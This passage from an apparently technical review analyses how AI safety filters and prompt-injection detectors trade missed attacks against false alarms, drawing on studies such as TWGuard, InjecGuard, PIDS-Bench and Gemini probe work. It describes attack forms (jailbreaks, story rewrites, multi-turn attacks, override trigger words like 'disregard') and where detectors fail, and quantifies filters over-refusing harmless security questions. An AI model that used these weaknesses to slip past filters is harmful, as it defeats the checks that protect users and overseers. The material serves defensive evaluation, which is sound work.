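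The attack rows in version 1.3 raised both recall and false positives. On the 532 harmless texts in BeaverTails, the filter made about 66 more false alarms, an increase of 35%. Recall grew by roughly 60% on Mosscap and by 15% on WildJailbreak. When harm is rare, precision is roughly proportional to recall divided by the false-positive rate, so it rises if recall grows by the larger factor. If the harmless traffic resembled BeaverTails, the retraining would therefore raise precision against attacks like Mosscap's and lower it against attacks like WildJailbreak's. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would be around 0.2% in both cases, because the filter flags so many harmless texts of this kind.

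The results for version 1.4 are harder to interpret. Its recall on Mosscap moved by about one point in either direction, and its false-positive rate on BeaverTails fell slightly, but its F1 on ToxicChat dropped by 8.6 points. It is unclear from F1 alone whether misses or false alarms increased. Addagada attributes the drop to the new rows making the filter more inclined to treat ordinary conversation as financial. But the evaluation counts a text in a financial category as not flagged, so if toxic messages moved into those categories, misses would increase and false alarms would not.

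These are a developer's own figures, and version 1.4 has results from only one training run. Version 1.3 has an F1 on ToxicChat of 0.624 in one comparison and 0.220 in another, and the difference is unexplained. The scoring rule also affected the results. When Addagada stopped counting financial categories as harmful, version 1's F1 on ToxicChat rose by 10.5 points without any retraining, which is more than the drop attributed to 19,118 new rows.

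Addagada tried the opposite in version 1.2, adding about 13,000 harmless conversational rows to reduce false alarms, but abandoned it because recall on injections fell too far. Both results are what one would expect if changing the proportion of harmful training examples shifts every score up or down, which has the same effect as moving the cutoff. The large gains on Mosscap suggest that the filter also learned to recognise new attacks, but the two effects can't be separated without figures for precision at equal recall.

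### Changing the balance of harmful and harmless examples

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) provide a cleaner comparison by retraining Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter filter from Meta, on prompts from Taiwan. Their main training set had a realistic mix, with 7.18% of prompts unsafe. Two smaller sets were about half unsafe, one with machine-generated attacks and one without. The test used 133 unsafe and 532 harmless prompts.

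| Filter | Training prompts | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 before retraining | – | 0.564 | 0.026 | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| Natural balance | 16,267 | 0.940 | 0.002 | 0.992 | 0.970 |
| Equal balance, with generated attacks | 2,336 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 0.962 | 0.950 |
| Equal balance, without them | 1,078 | 0.977 | 0.017 | 0.935 | 0.952 |

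Every retrained version had higher recall and higher precision than the original filter. The original had missed 58 unsafe prompts. About 69% of them phrased an insult or a harmful request as a casual question, which is a Taiwanese internet convention, and others used Taiwanese Hokkien slang written in Chinese characters. The new data trained the filter to recognise this language, so it could catch more unsafe prompts without flagging prompts more readily in general.

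The choice of balance mattered much less. The natural set and the larger balanced set each contain about 1,168 unsafe prompts, but the natural set has roughly 13,900 more harmless ones. Using about 13 times as many harmless prompts of the same kind should be like raising the balanced filter's cutoff from 50% to 93%. The results fit this, as the natural balance gave 1 false alarm and 8 misses, while the equal balance gave 5 of each.

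The natural version also had slightly higher precision at most levels of recall. Chu and colleagues attribute this to its realistic proportions, but it could also be due to a greater variety of harmless examples, or to chance, since a few prompts decide the ranking in this test. A balanced set with as many prompts as the natural one would help to separate these explanations.

If 0.1% of prompts were harmful, the measured rates would give the three retrained versions precisions of 33%, 9% and 5%. Even 33% may be too high, because Chu and colleagues took their harmless prompts from texts that an automatic screening had scored low on toxicity. A filter makes fewer mistakes on such texts than on harmless ones that look suspicious.

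Counting doubtful prompts as harmful had a much worse effect. Qwen3Guard, another filter in the comparison, sorts prompts into safe, controversial and unsafe. Flagging controversial prompts as well as unsafe ones improved its F1 but tripled its false-positive rate, to 0.039. Of the 21 false positives, 18 involved politics, including a request to write a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

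### Generating attacks to train on

Attacks are scarce in real data, so developers often generate more. Chu and colleagues had a language model without safety training rewrite each of 882 harmless prompts, many of them slightly suspicious, into three unsafe versions. Human labellers accepted 633 of the 2,646 candidates. Labelling every candidate as an attack without this check would have trained the filter on many texts that were not clearly unsafe. Such labels could also make the filter more likely to rely on trigger words, a common fault in injection detectors.

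In the balanced training sets, adding the generated attacks reduced false alarms from 9 to 5 but raised misses from 3 to 5. The area under the precision–recall curve hardly changed (0.952 to 0.950), so the filter appears to have moved along much the same curve, towards fewer flags. Near-copies of harmless prompts may have taught the filter to tell suspicious requests from dangerous ones. But Chu and colleagues also roughly doubled the number of harmless prompts to keep the set balanced, and that could account for the difference.

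The language model that wrote these attacks had no access to the filter's scores, so the experiment does not test adversarial training in the stricter sense, where a program searches for attacks that the current filter misses and the developer retrains the filter on them.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model used as a filter can write out its reasoning before it answers "safe" or "unsafe". In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps when few false alarms are acceptable. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on safety examples with written reasoning, then ran it on nine test sets, once with reasoning and once with an immediate verdict. The score was the probability the model gave to the word "Unsafe" when giving its verdict.

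| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default cutoff of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |

At the default cutoff, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of harmful texts but flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. With false positives held to 1%, it caught less than a fifth as many harmful texts. An operator who compared the two versions on accuracy would choose the one with reasoning, although it catches far fewer harmful texts at every false-positive rate in the table. If these averages held in traffic where one text in 1,000 is harmful, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give a precision of 3.6% with reasoning and 16.5% without it.

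The cause was overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for wrong verdicts. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and mistakes tended to have less extreme scores. Raising the cutoff removes false alarms without losing true detections only if the false alarms score lower. If 2% of harmless texts score as high as the most obvious attacks, no cutoff can bring the false-positive rate down to 1% without missing nearly all the attacks. On XSTest, one of the nine test sets, recall fell from 97.4% at the default cutoff to zero at a 1% false-positive rate.

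Chegini and colleagues also stopped the reasoning after each word or part of a word and recorded the score at that point. For one harmless ToxicChat message, the estimated chance of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. On average, the scores of false positives rose steadily as the reasoning went on. This evidence is weakened by a selection effect that partly explains the rise, since a text counts as a false positive only if its final score is high.

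Other figures support the explanation. At the default cutoff, Llama 3 before fine-tuning wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless texts when it gave an immediate verdict. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and created only 63 new mistakes, but the remaining false alarms had scores so close to 1 that a stricter cutoff could not remove them.

Fine-tuning had opposite effects in the two modes. With reasoning, it raised accuracy by 2.9 points but cut recall at 1% from 29.5% to 13.8%. With an immediate verdict, it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points but raised recall at 1% from 31.8% to 40.0%. A developer who chose between the training runs by accuracy would have rejected the one that improved recall at 1%, the more relevant measure where false alarms are especially harmful.

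The size of the effect depends on the model. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 and one of the Qwen models lost only about 2 points of recall at 1% when they reasoned. The recall of QwQ, which its developers trained specifically to reason, fell from 31.7% to 8.1%. Reasoning did help on some individual test sets.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 did not solve the problem. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so many texts get the same score and the operator cannot place a cutoff between them. For QwQ without reasoning, recall at 1% was zero on five of the nine sets. Instructing the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain worked better, raising QwQ's recall at 1% on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but an immediate verdict still did better overall.

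The most useful remedy was to average the scores the model gave with and without reasoning. On safety tests of five ordinary language models, the average kept most or all of the accuracy gained from reasoning, and its recall at 1% stayed within about 3 points of the recall from an immediate verdict. But averaging rarely improved much on the immediate verdict, and it requires running the model twice.

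### Tuning the instructions and the cutoff

Researchers at Google DeepMind encountered the same trade-off when they built filters for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their attempts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some filters were Gemini models with written instructions. Others were probes, small classifiers that need very little compute because they read the internal activations of the model they protect.

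None of the eight alternative prompts written to improve the instructions had both a lower miss rate and a lower false-positive rate than the original. Some were much simpler, while others added guidance based on earlier classifiers' mistakes. Across all nine prompts, false positives rose at a roughly constant rate as misses fell. The paper describes the data for this comparison as test data in the text but as training data in a chart caption, so it is unclear how well the result would hold for new requests. Still, rewording the instructions seems to have had much the same effect as moving a cutoff.

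For probes, Kramár and colleagues chose the cutoff that minimised a weighted sum of error rates. They first gave the miss rate a weight of 1 and the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50. This produced very few false alarms but too many misses, so they raised the weight on misses to 5.

| Error | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
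| Harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The final weights are 50 on the false-alarm rate and 5 on the miss rate. Because they apply to rates, and harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, a single false alarm counts for much less than a single miss. With one attack per 999 harmless prompts, the final weights treat a missed attack as about as bad as 100 false alarms, and the original weights treat it as about as bad as 20. In a million messages at that prevalence, the change would catch 81 more short attacks but raise about 4,900 more false alarms, or 60 for each extra attack caught. Precision would fall from 28% to 12%. The change is worthwhile if a missed attack does about as much harm as 100 false alarms, but not if it does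 only about as much as 20.

Combining two filters worked better than tuning one in a test by Kramár and colleagues. They gave the probe two cutoffs. It passed prompts that scored below the lower cutoff, flagged those above the higher one and sent the 8% in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either filter alone, although the margins of error were wide. The second filter adds information where the first is least certain, so the combination does not have to trade false positives for false negatives. Anthropic has studied a similar arrangement for its own classifiers.

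### Searching for a better filter automatically

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to search for better probes. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, building on the versions that score best. The search started from a standard attention probe, which gives more weight to some parts of a prompt than others, and tried about 2,500 designs. The score was a weighted measure of validation errors that did not include jailbreaks.

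| Error on test data | Starting design | Early design from the search | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 43.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |

The search found a real improvement, above all on very long prompts. It also found designs that were much worse at catching known jailbreaks, which its score did not include. A stricter cutoff does not fully explain this. Under the earlier weights, the starting and final designs both flagged less than 0.1% of ordinary prompts, but the starting design missed 1.7% of known jailbreaks and the final design missed 47.3%. This resembles over-optimisation on one kind of attack, though detection of stories improved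 even though the score did not include them either.

Some of the apparent progress was luck. A probe's results vary with the random seed used in training, so a search that keeps the best scores partly selects for lucky seeds. Kramár and colleagues think this explains a large early drop in the error, and the final designs improved less on test data than the search scores suggested. They reduced the problem by training each candidate several times. In a separate search for better attack prompts, the scoring program counted a missing response as a success, so AlphaEvolve sometimes produced text long enough to crash the servers.

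A smaller study shows what can go wrong when the score is poor. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with all 48 combinations of four optional safety instructions and three filter settings. Each combination was tested on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. Optuna, a standard tuning program, then searched for the best combination with fewer tests and found settings close to the best ones in about an eighth of the time.

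But the same classifier acted as both filter and judge. In the "mild" setting, the filter replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or more with a fixed refusal, yet the judge still counted 90% of jailbreaks as successful. If the judge also used a cutoff of 0.5, all of those supposed successes must have been refusals, because the filter let through only answers that scored lower. The classifier scored the prompt and answer together, so the prompt may have caused the high scores. A search guided by such a measure cannot reliably identify better filters.

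The study had no measure of false alarms either. For harmless prompts, it recorded how often the classifier rated the final answer as harmful. Refusing a harmless request could improve that figure, so the search did not penalise such refusals. The "strict" setting was also the more permissive of the two filters, because it blocked only answers that scored at least 0.8.

### Over-fitting a cutoff to a finite sample

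Each of Optuna's 24 trials used only 10 prompts of each type. If all 24 combinations had the same true malware success rate of 45% and their results were independent, the lowest observed rate would be about 16% on average, purely by luck. Abdulkadir guarded against this by retesting the top five on all 50 prompts. The same luck affects any cutoff, prompt or filter that a developer chooses because it did well on a particular sample.

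Even a single filter with a cutoff fixed in advance can look far better than it is if it is tested on too few harmless texts. Suppose it flags none of 1,000. If its true false-positive rate is F, the chance of this result is (1 − F)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when F is about 0.3%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is therefore about 0.3%, or roughly 3/n for a sample of n harmless texts with no false positives. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 0.3% gives a precision of 23%, while the sample's rate of zero would give 100%.

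| Harmless texts tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Precision at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | 1.4% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 23% |
| 3,300 | 0.09% | 50% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% |

Semalith's headline claim of zero false positives rests on 208 harmless requests to AI agents, the smallest sample in the table. Addagada acknowledges the uncertainty and gives an upper limit of 1.8%, using a slightly different method. A bigger concern is that 169 rows of the training data matched prompts in this test. Addagada reports this contamination as 0.22%, which is a share of the 76,204 training rows. The share of the 208 test prompts affected could be far higher, depending on how many rows matched the same prompt.

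TWGuard's single false alarm in 532 is not much more informative than none would be, because it is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.005% to 1%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision could therefore be anywhere from 95% down to 8%.

A developer might also set the cutoff just above the highest-scoring harmless text in the sample. This guarantees no false positives on those 1,000 texts, however bad the filter is. A new harmless text is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,001, so it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring highest and being wrongly flagged. The expected false-positive rate is therefore about 0.1%, which would lower precision to 47% at 90% recall. The true rate also has a 5% chance of being above 0.3%.

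A perfect result means even less when the filter was chosen from several. A filter with a true false-positive rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of making no errors on 1,000 texts. If 20 such filters make errors independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks perfect. Real filters often fail on the same texts, so the chance would usually be lower. Testing the chosen filter once on fresh texts removes this bias. Kramár and colleagues did this after training 100 copies of each probe and keeping the one with the best validation result. On separate test prompts, the chosen copies usually beat a typical copy of the same design, but in one case the chosen copy did worse.

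Fresh texts help only if they resemble the traffic the filter will receive. Kramár and colleagues chose their cutoffs on short prompts and then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of long ones. Its score depended on the highest values anywhere in the prompt, so a longer prompt had more chances to cross the cutoff. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing it, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would be flagged 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The design they preferred averaged scores over windows of ten tokens before taking the highest average, and it flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

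## Tests of finished filters on harmless inputs that resemble attacks

Most harmless texts in an ordinary test set look nothing like an attack, so the overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate on those that do. *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, reports one detector that flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in an ordinary test set and 38% of a set of harmless texts about security and AI systems. If ten of the 1,000 harmless texts in a test set were about those subjects, the detector would flag about 16 in all, an overall rate of 1.6%. That rate would look acceptable, although users asking about security would get a refusal more than a third of the time.

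Researchers therefore build separate sets of hard benign inputs, which are harmless texts that share words, topics or form with harmful ones. They can write these texts to a specification to control their content, or select them from real conversations to keep the language natural. In both cases they have to check the labels, because an attack mislabelled as harmless counts as a false alarm when the filter correctly flags it.

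### The word "ignore"

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences containing words typical of prompt injections. To find these trigger words, Li and Liu compared word frequencies in known injections and ordinary requests, and picked out words that ranked much higher among the injections. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, which were then checked manually.

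Li and Liu suspected that injection detectors were prone to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany a label in its training data. "Ignore" is common in injections and rare in ordinary requests, so a detector can reduce its training error by reacting to the word alone. For example, the open-source detector ProtectAI v2 flagged a question about whether the user could ignore a warning in their code, and its attention weights were heavily concentrated on "ignore".

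The table gives the share of NotInject sentences that each detector wrongly flagged, along with its average recall on two sets of real attacks.

| Detector | One trigger word | Two | Three | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 24% | 52% | 54% | 49% |
| LakeraGuard | 10% | 7% | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, asked to classify | 4% | 14% | 21% | 79% |
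| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 28% |
| InjecGuard | 9% | 11% | 19% | 77% |

False alarms generally increased with the number of trigger words, except where a detector already flagged nearly everything. Two other open-source detectors, Deepset and Fmops, flagged more than 92% of the sentences at every level. Small differences mean little here. For example, LakeraGuard's drop from 10% to 7% is a difference of three sentences.

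Li and Liu compare these results with random guessing, which would pass half the sentences. That is a poor baseline for NotInject, which contains no attacks, because a filter that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful content, comes close to perfect on NotInject but misses 72% of attacks when tested on them.

### How far retraining helped

Li and Liu trained InjecGuard, the detector in the last row, to avoid the shortcut. They first trained a model on public datasets, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the model flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the model from scratch.

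| Harmless sentences generated | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

The first 500 sentences improved both measures. After that, each further drop in false alarms came with a loss of recall, and with 2,000 sentences the detector caught fewer attacks than it had with none. Li and Liu call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", but that description fits only the first 500 sentences. In an earlier step, adding 435 attacks in unusual formats, such as emails and spreadsheets, had raised recall from 70.2% to 76.0% but also raised false alarms on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%.

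The gain on NotInject probably overstates the improvement. Li and Liu chose to retrain on 1,000 sentences because the resulting version had the best average across the tests, including NotInject. GPT-4o-mini also wrote both the retraining sentences and the test sentences, using the same instructions, so InjecGuard may partly have learned to recognise harmless sentences written by GPT-4o-mini. On difficult harmless texts from a different benchmark, the retraining reduced false alarms only from 12.1% to 8.9%. InjecGuard still flagged 24% of the harmless prompts in the WildGuard benchmark.

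### Written and selected texts in PIDS-Bench

*PIDS-Bench* can test this suspicion because its 1,472 hard benign inputs come from both kinds of source. The experimenters wrote 600 of them in eight categories, such as security lessons, technical documentation and role-play. They selected the other 872 from three public collections of instructions and conversations by filtering for topics such as security and system prompts, without using any detector's verdicts. In a check of 200 texts, the first annotator judged 197 clearly harmless, and a second annotator, who did not know those judgements, agreed on 199 of the 200.

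The experimenters trained three detectors on 27,093 texts, about half of them injections. One used only counts of words and word pairs, and the other two were fine-tuned versions of the language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The table shows results at a cutoff of 0.5, averaged over five training runs for the language models.

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Written hard texts flagged | Selected hard texts flagged |
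|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 5.1% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 48.1% | 31.4% |

On the ordinary test, the area under DeBERTa's precision–recall curve was 0.9985, so it ranked almost every injection above almost every harmless text. The paper concludes that the false alarms are not a ranking failure. But that test set contains few hard texts. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the hard benign inputs a score of at least 0.9, which ranks them among the attacks.

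Those scores are also why a stricter cutoff helped so little. The experimenters tried every cutoff on every training run, and none kept F1 on the ordinary test at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the selected texts. Among cutoffs that met the F1 condition, DeBERTa's lowest flagging rate averaged 22.6%. The experimenters also chose a cutoff using the hard texts' labels, which no operator could do in advance. Even then, getting DistilBERT's flagging rate over all the hard texts down to 10% reduced its recall to 78.9%.

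They then added 419 harmless texts about security to the training data, written in much the same way as the 600 in the test but with no overlap.

| Detector | Hard texts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Written | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | Selected | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Written | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | Selected | 46.1% | 39.0% |

F1 on the ordinary test did not fall. DeBERTa still flagged nearly a third of the texts from public collections, and DistilBERT's improvement on these varied too much across the five runs to be reliable. Smaller additions of 100, 200 or 300 texts showed no trend towards fewer false alarms on them either. A benchmark that used only texts written for the purpose, as NotInject does, would have made the problem look almost solved. The experiment did not include adding harmless texts selected from real conversations, which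 would be the obvious next step.

The selected texts are harder for only some detectors. ProtectAI v2, which the experimenters used without retraining, flagged 41.0% of the written texts but 8.3% of the selected ones, and it caught 85.8% of the injections in the ordinary test. The harmless texts that a detector flags therefore seem to depend on its training data, and a low false-positive rate on one hard set is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

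### Which features cause the false alarms

The word-count detector flags harmless inputs because it gives large weights to "disregard", "system" and "hidden". Words that suggest overriding instructions appear in 22.7% of the selected texts. The detector gave a 72% chance of being an injection to a harmless request about why it would be risky to tell a legal research tool to disregard its system prompt.

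DeBERTa also flagged texts more often in some forms than in others. Among the selected texts, it flagged 59.1% of those phrased as instructions to play a role, imagine a situation or run something, compared with 24.7% of the rest. The experimenters also reformatted 333 of the hard benign inputs in three ways. DeBERTa flagged 72% of them when they were wrapped in JSON, a data format that software tools often return to AI agents. It flagged 80% when other text surrounded them, and 92% when they began with a phrase resembling a system prompt. These texts were already difficult, so the rates do not apply to tool outputs in general, but a detector tested on plain messages probably needs a separate test before it reads an agent's tool outputs.

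Some false alarms have no obvious connection with attacks. The word-count detector flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts but 25.2% of 250 texts from cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate shortcuts based on trigger words, position and topic. To test the trigger-word shortcut, they deleted the trigger words from the NotInject sentences that contained three each, then reran five detectors.

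| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Deleting the trigger words removed more than half of ProtectAI v2's false alarms and most of those from PromptGuard 2, a newer version of Meta's detector. It removed less than a fifth of the false alarms from the other three detectors. One of these, LakeraGuard, flagged only 9.1% of ordinary harmless texts, so something else about the test sentences must have caused its false alarms. The paper's claim that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50% goes beyond this evidence, because every sentence had three trigger words and the comparison was with a different set of texts.

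LakeraGuard's 58.5% is also nearly three times the rate Li and Liu measured on the same sentences. The service may have changed, or the two teams may have used different settings. A published false-positive rate for a commercial filter may not describe the service a customer gets a year later.

The evidence on how a text's position in the prompt affects errors comes from language models trained to resist injections, not from separate filters. Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Mistral model trained with the SecAlign method left 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second unanswered. The original Mistral left fewer than 3% unanswered in either position. Injections in the training data usually follow a legitimate task, so the model had apparently learned to ignore whatever comes later.

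The same test is less convincing for Llama 3, because the prompt put the second question in a separate field for input data. One of the training methods, StruQ, teaches a model to give less weight to instructions in that field, so leaving the question unanswered may have been the intended result of the training.

The evidence that unfamiliar topics cause errors is weaker still. After StruQ training, Llama 3's average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8%. Li and colleagues attribute this to subjects missing from the training data, but they didn't test familiar subjects for comparison, so the training may have made the model worse at answering questions on any subject.

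### Holding false alarms to 1%

Detectors can look much weaker when an operator allows few false alarms, even without a test set designed to be hard. Jacob and colleagues tested PromptGuard on a mix of chatbot messages and requests from applications, counting only its "injection" verdicts and not its separate jailbreak category.

| Cutoff | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
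| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

With its cutoff raised so that it flagged only about 1% of harmless inputs, PromptGuard missed 44% of the attacks it had caught at the default cutoff. More than 60% of the original false alarms scored above 0.999, so removing most of them required a cutoff even closer to 1. If one message in 1,000 were an injection, the change would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Meta had reported a recall of 71% at a false-positive rate of 1% on its own test data.

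A single summary of the ROC curve can also favour the wrong detector.

| Detector | Area under ROC curve | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa version | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, 8-billion-parameter version | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

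InjecGuard has a much smaller area under the curve than PromptGuard but catches more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. At 0.1%, PromptGuard catches more. An operator has to know how many false alarms are acceptable before choosing between them.

Jacob and colleagues trained their own detector, PromptShield. Its two versions perform very differently, which the researchers attribute to model size. But the training data matters too, because the smaller version catches twice as many attacks as InjecGuard at a 1% false-alarm rate, even though both use the same underlying model. The training data included ordinary chatbot conversations, and leaving these out increased false alarms on such conversations.

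PromptShield also had an advantage over its competitors because many of its training and test attacks followed the same four templates, although they came from different datasets and used different linking phrases. The comparison therefore measures its performance on a familiar type of attack. Jacob and colleagues also set each detector's cutoff on the test data, so all the recall figures at fixed false-positive rates may be somewhat optimistic. They acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data.

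### Demanding 99% recall

An operator who insists on catching nearly every attack also gets more false flags. When the attack detector CLASP had to reach 99% recall, its precision in one setting fell from 97% to 81%, which means false flags rose from about 3 for every 100 correct ones to about 23. On unfamiliar types of attack, its precision at 99% recall was close to zero.

A few unrecognised attacks are enough to cause such a collapse. Suppose a detector gives 98% of attacks very high scores but scores the other 2% the same way as harmless texts. At 98% recall, it might have almost no false alarms. To reach 99%, it has to catch half of the remaining attacks, which means lowering the cutoff until it also flags half of all harmless texts. With an unfamiliar type of attack, the share that scores like harmless texts can be far larger than 2%.

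### Scanning a long document in pieces

Many small detectors can process only a few hundred tokens at a time; InjecGuard's limit is 512. An operator can check a longer document by splitting it into windows and flagging the whole document if the detector flags any window. Each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm, as extra length did for one of the Gemini probes.

If the detector wrongly flags each harmless window with probability F, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document of k windows is 1 − (1 − F)ᵏ. With 402 windows and an error rate of 1% per window, that is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰², or 98%.

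| False-positive rate per window | Harmless 402-window documents flagged |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.05% | 18% |
| 0.0025% | 1% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the strictest that Jacob and colleagues tested, the detector would flag almost one harmless document in five. PromptShield's recall at that rate was 47.5%. To flag only 1% of harmless documents, the detector would need a false-positive rate of one window in 40,000. By the rule for finite samples given earlier, an operator would have to test about 120,000 harmless windows without a false alarm to be reasonably confident of that rate.

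Errors in real documents are unlikely to be independent. A security manual may set off a detector on dozens of pages, while a novel sets off none. If all the false alarms came from 1% of documents, and the detector flagged every window in those, it would flag only 1% of documents. The true figure lies between 1% and 98%, and an operator can find it only by testing whole documents. Clustered false alarms also fall repeatedly on the same users.

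### Filters for harmful content

XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, is the best-known hard set for harmful content. It contains 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts in similar language. A false-positive limit of 1% therefore allows only two false alarms, so a few safe prompts with extreme scores could explain why the reasoning filter described earlier fell to zero recall. XSTest can show that a filter makes confident mistakes, but it is too small to measure recall precisely at very low false-positive rates.

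Whether a text counts as harmless depends on what the filter is meant to detect. Li and Liu used all 450 XSTest prompts as harmless examples when they trained InjecGuard. That was reasonable, because even a request for help with a crime contains no prompt injection, though a filter for harmful content should flag it. Because InjecGuard was trained on these prompts, testing it on XSTest would measure its performance on its own training data.

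The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a harmful-content filter, flagged 18.0% of the hard texts in *PIDS-Bench*, while the injection detector DeBERTa flagged 38.3%. *PIDS-Bench* takes this as a sign that training on injections causes the excess false alarms. However, Llama Guard also caught only 42% of the injections in the ordinary test, while DeBERTa caught about 98%. Dividing recall by the false-positive rate on hard texts gives 2.3 for Llama Guard and 2.6 for DeBERTa. If all the harmless traffic consisted of such texts, the two filters would have similar precision, with Llama Guard's slightly lower.

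### From a hard test set to expected precision

The earlier *PIDS-Bench* figures, in which precision falls from 0.893 to 0.070 as injections become rarer, are for DeBERTa. Working backwards through the precision formula gives a false-positive rate of about 1.3%, close to the rate on the ordinary test, so these figures leave out the extra false alarms on hard texts.

False positives on harmless texts that resemble attacks matter more when such texts are common. The table assumes one injection for every 999 harmless texts, a recall of 98%, and false-positive rates of 1.3% on ordinary texts and 31% on hard ones, which is the rate for the selected texts.

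| Share of harmless texts that are hard | Overall false-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 31% | 0.3% |

Hard texts cause half of all false alarms once they make up about 4% of harmless traffic. A recipe site might never reach that share, while a help desk for security software could easily exceed it. A benchmark cannot measure a site's share of hard texts, because the benchmark's designers decide how many to include. The 872 texts in *PIDS-Bench* came from real collections, but they had all passed a topic filter, so their number does not show how often people write hard texts.

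A benchmark's designers also choose its prevalence of injections. To estimate both this prevalence and the frequency of hard harmless texts in its own traffic, an operator would have to label a random sample of incoming texts, including those that the filter passed. A sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate how common hard harmless texts are. But at one injection per 1,000 texts, it would contain only about ten injections, which would allow only a rough estimate of prevalence.

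## Records from filters in use

Companies that run filters on real traffic seldom publish precision. They usually publish a refusal rate, the share of all queries that the filter blocks, which counts correct refusals and false alarms together. With prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

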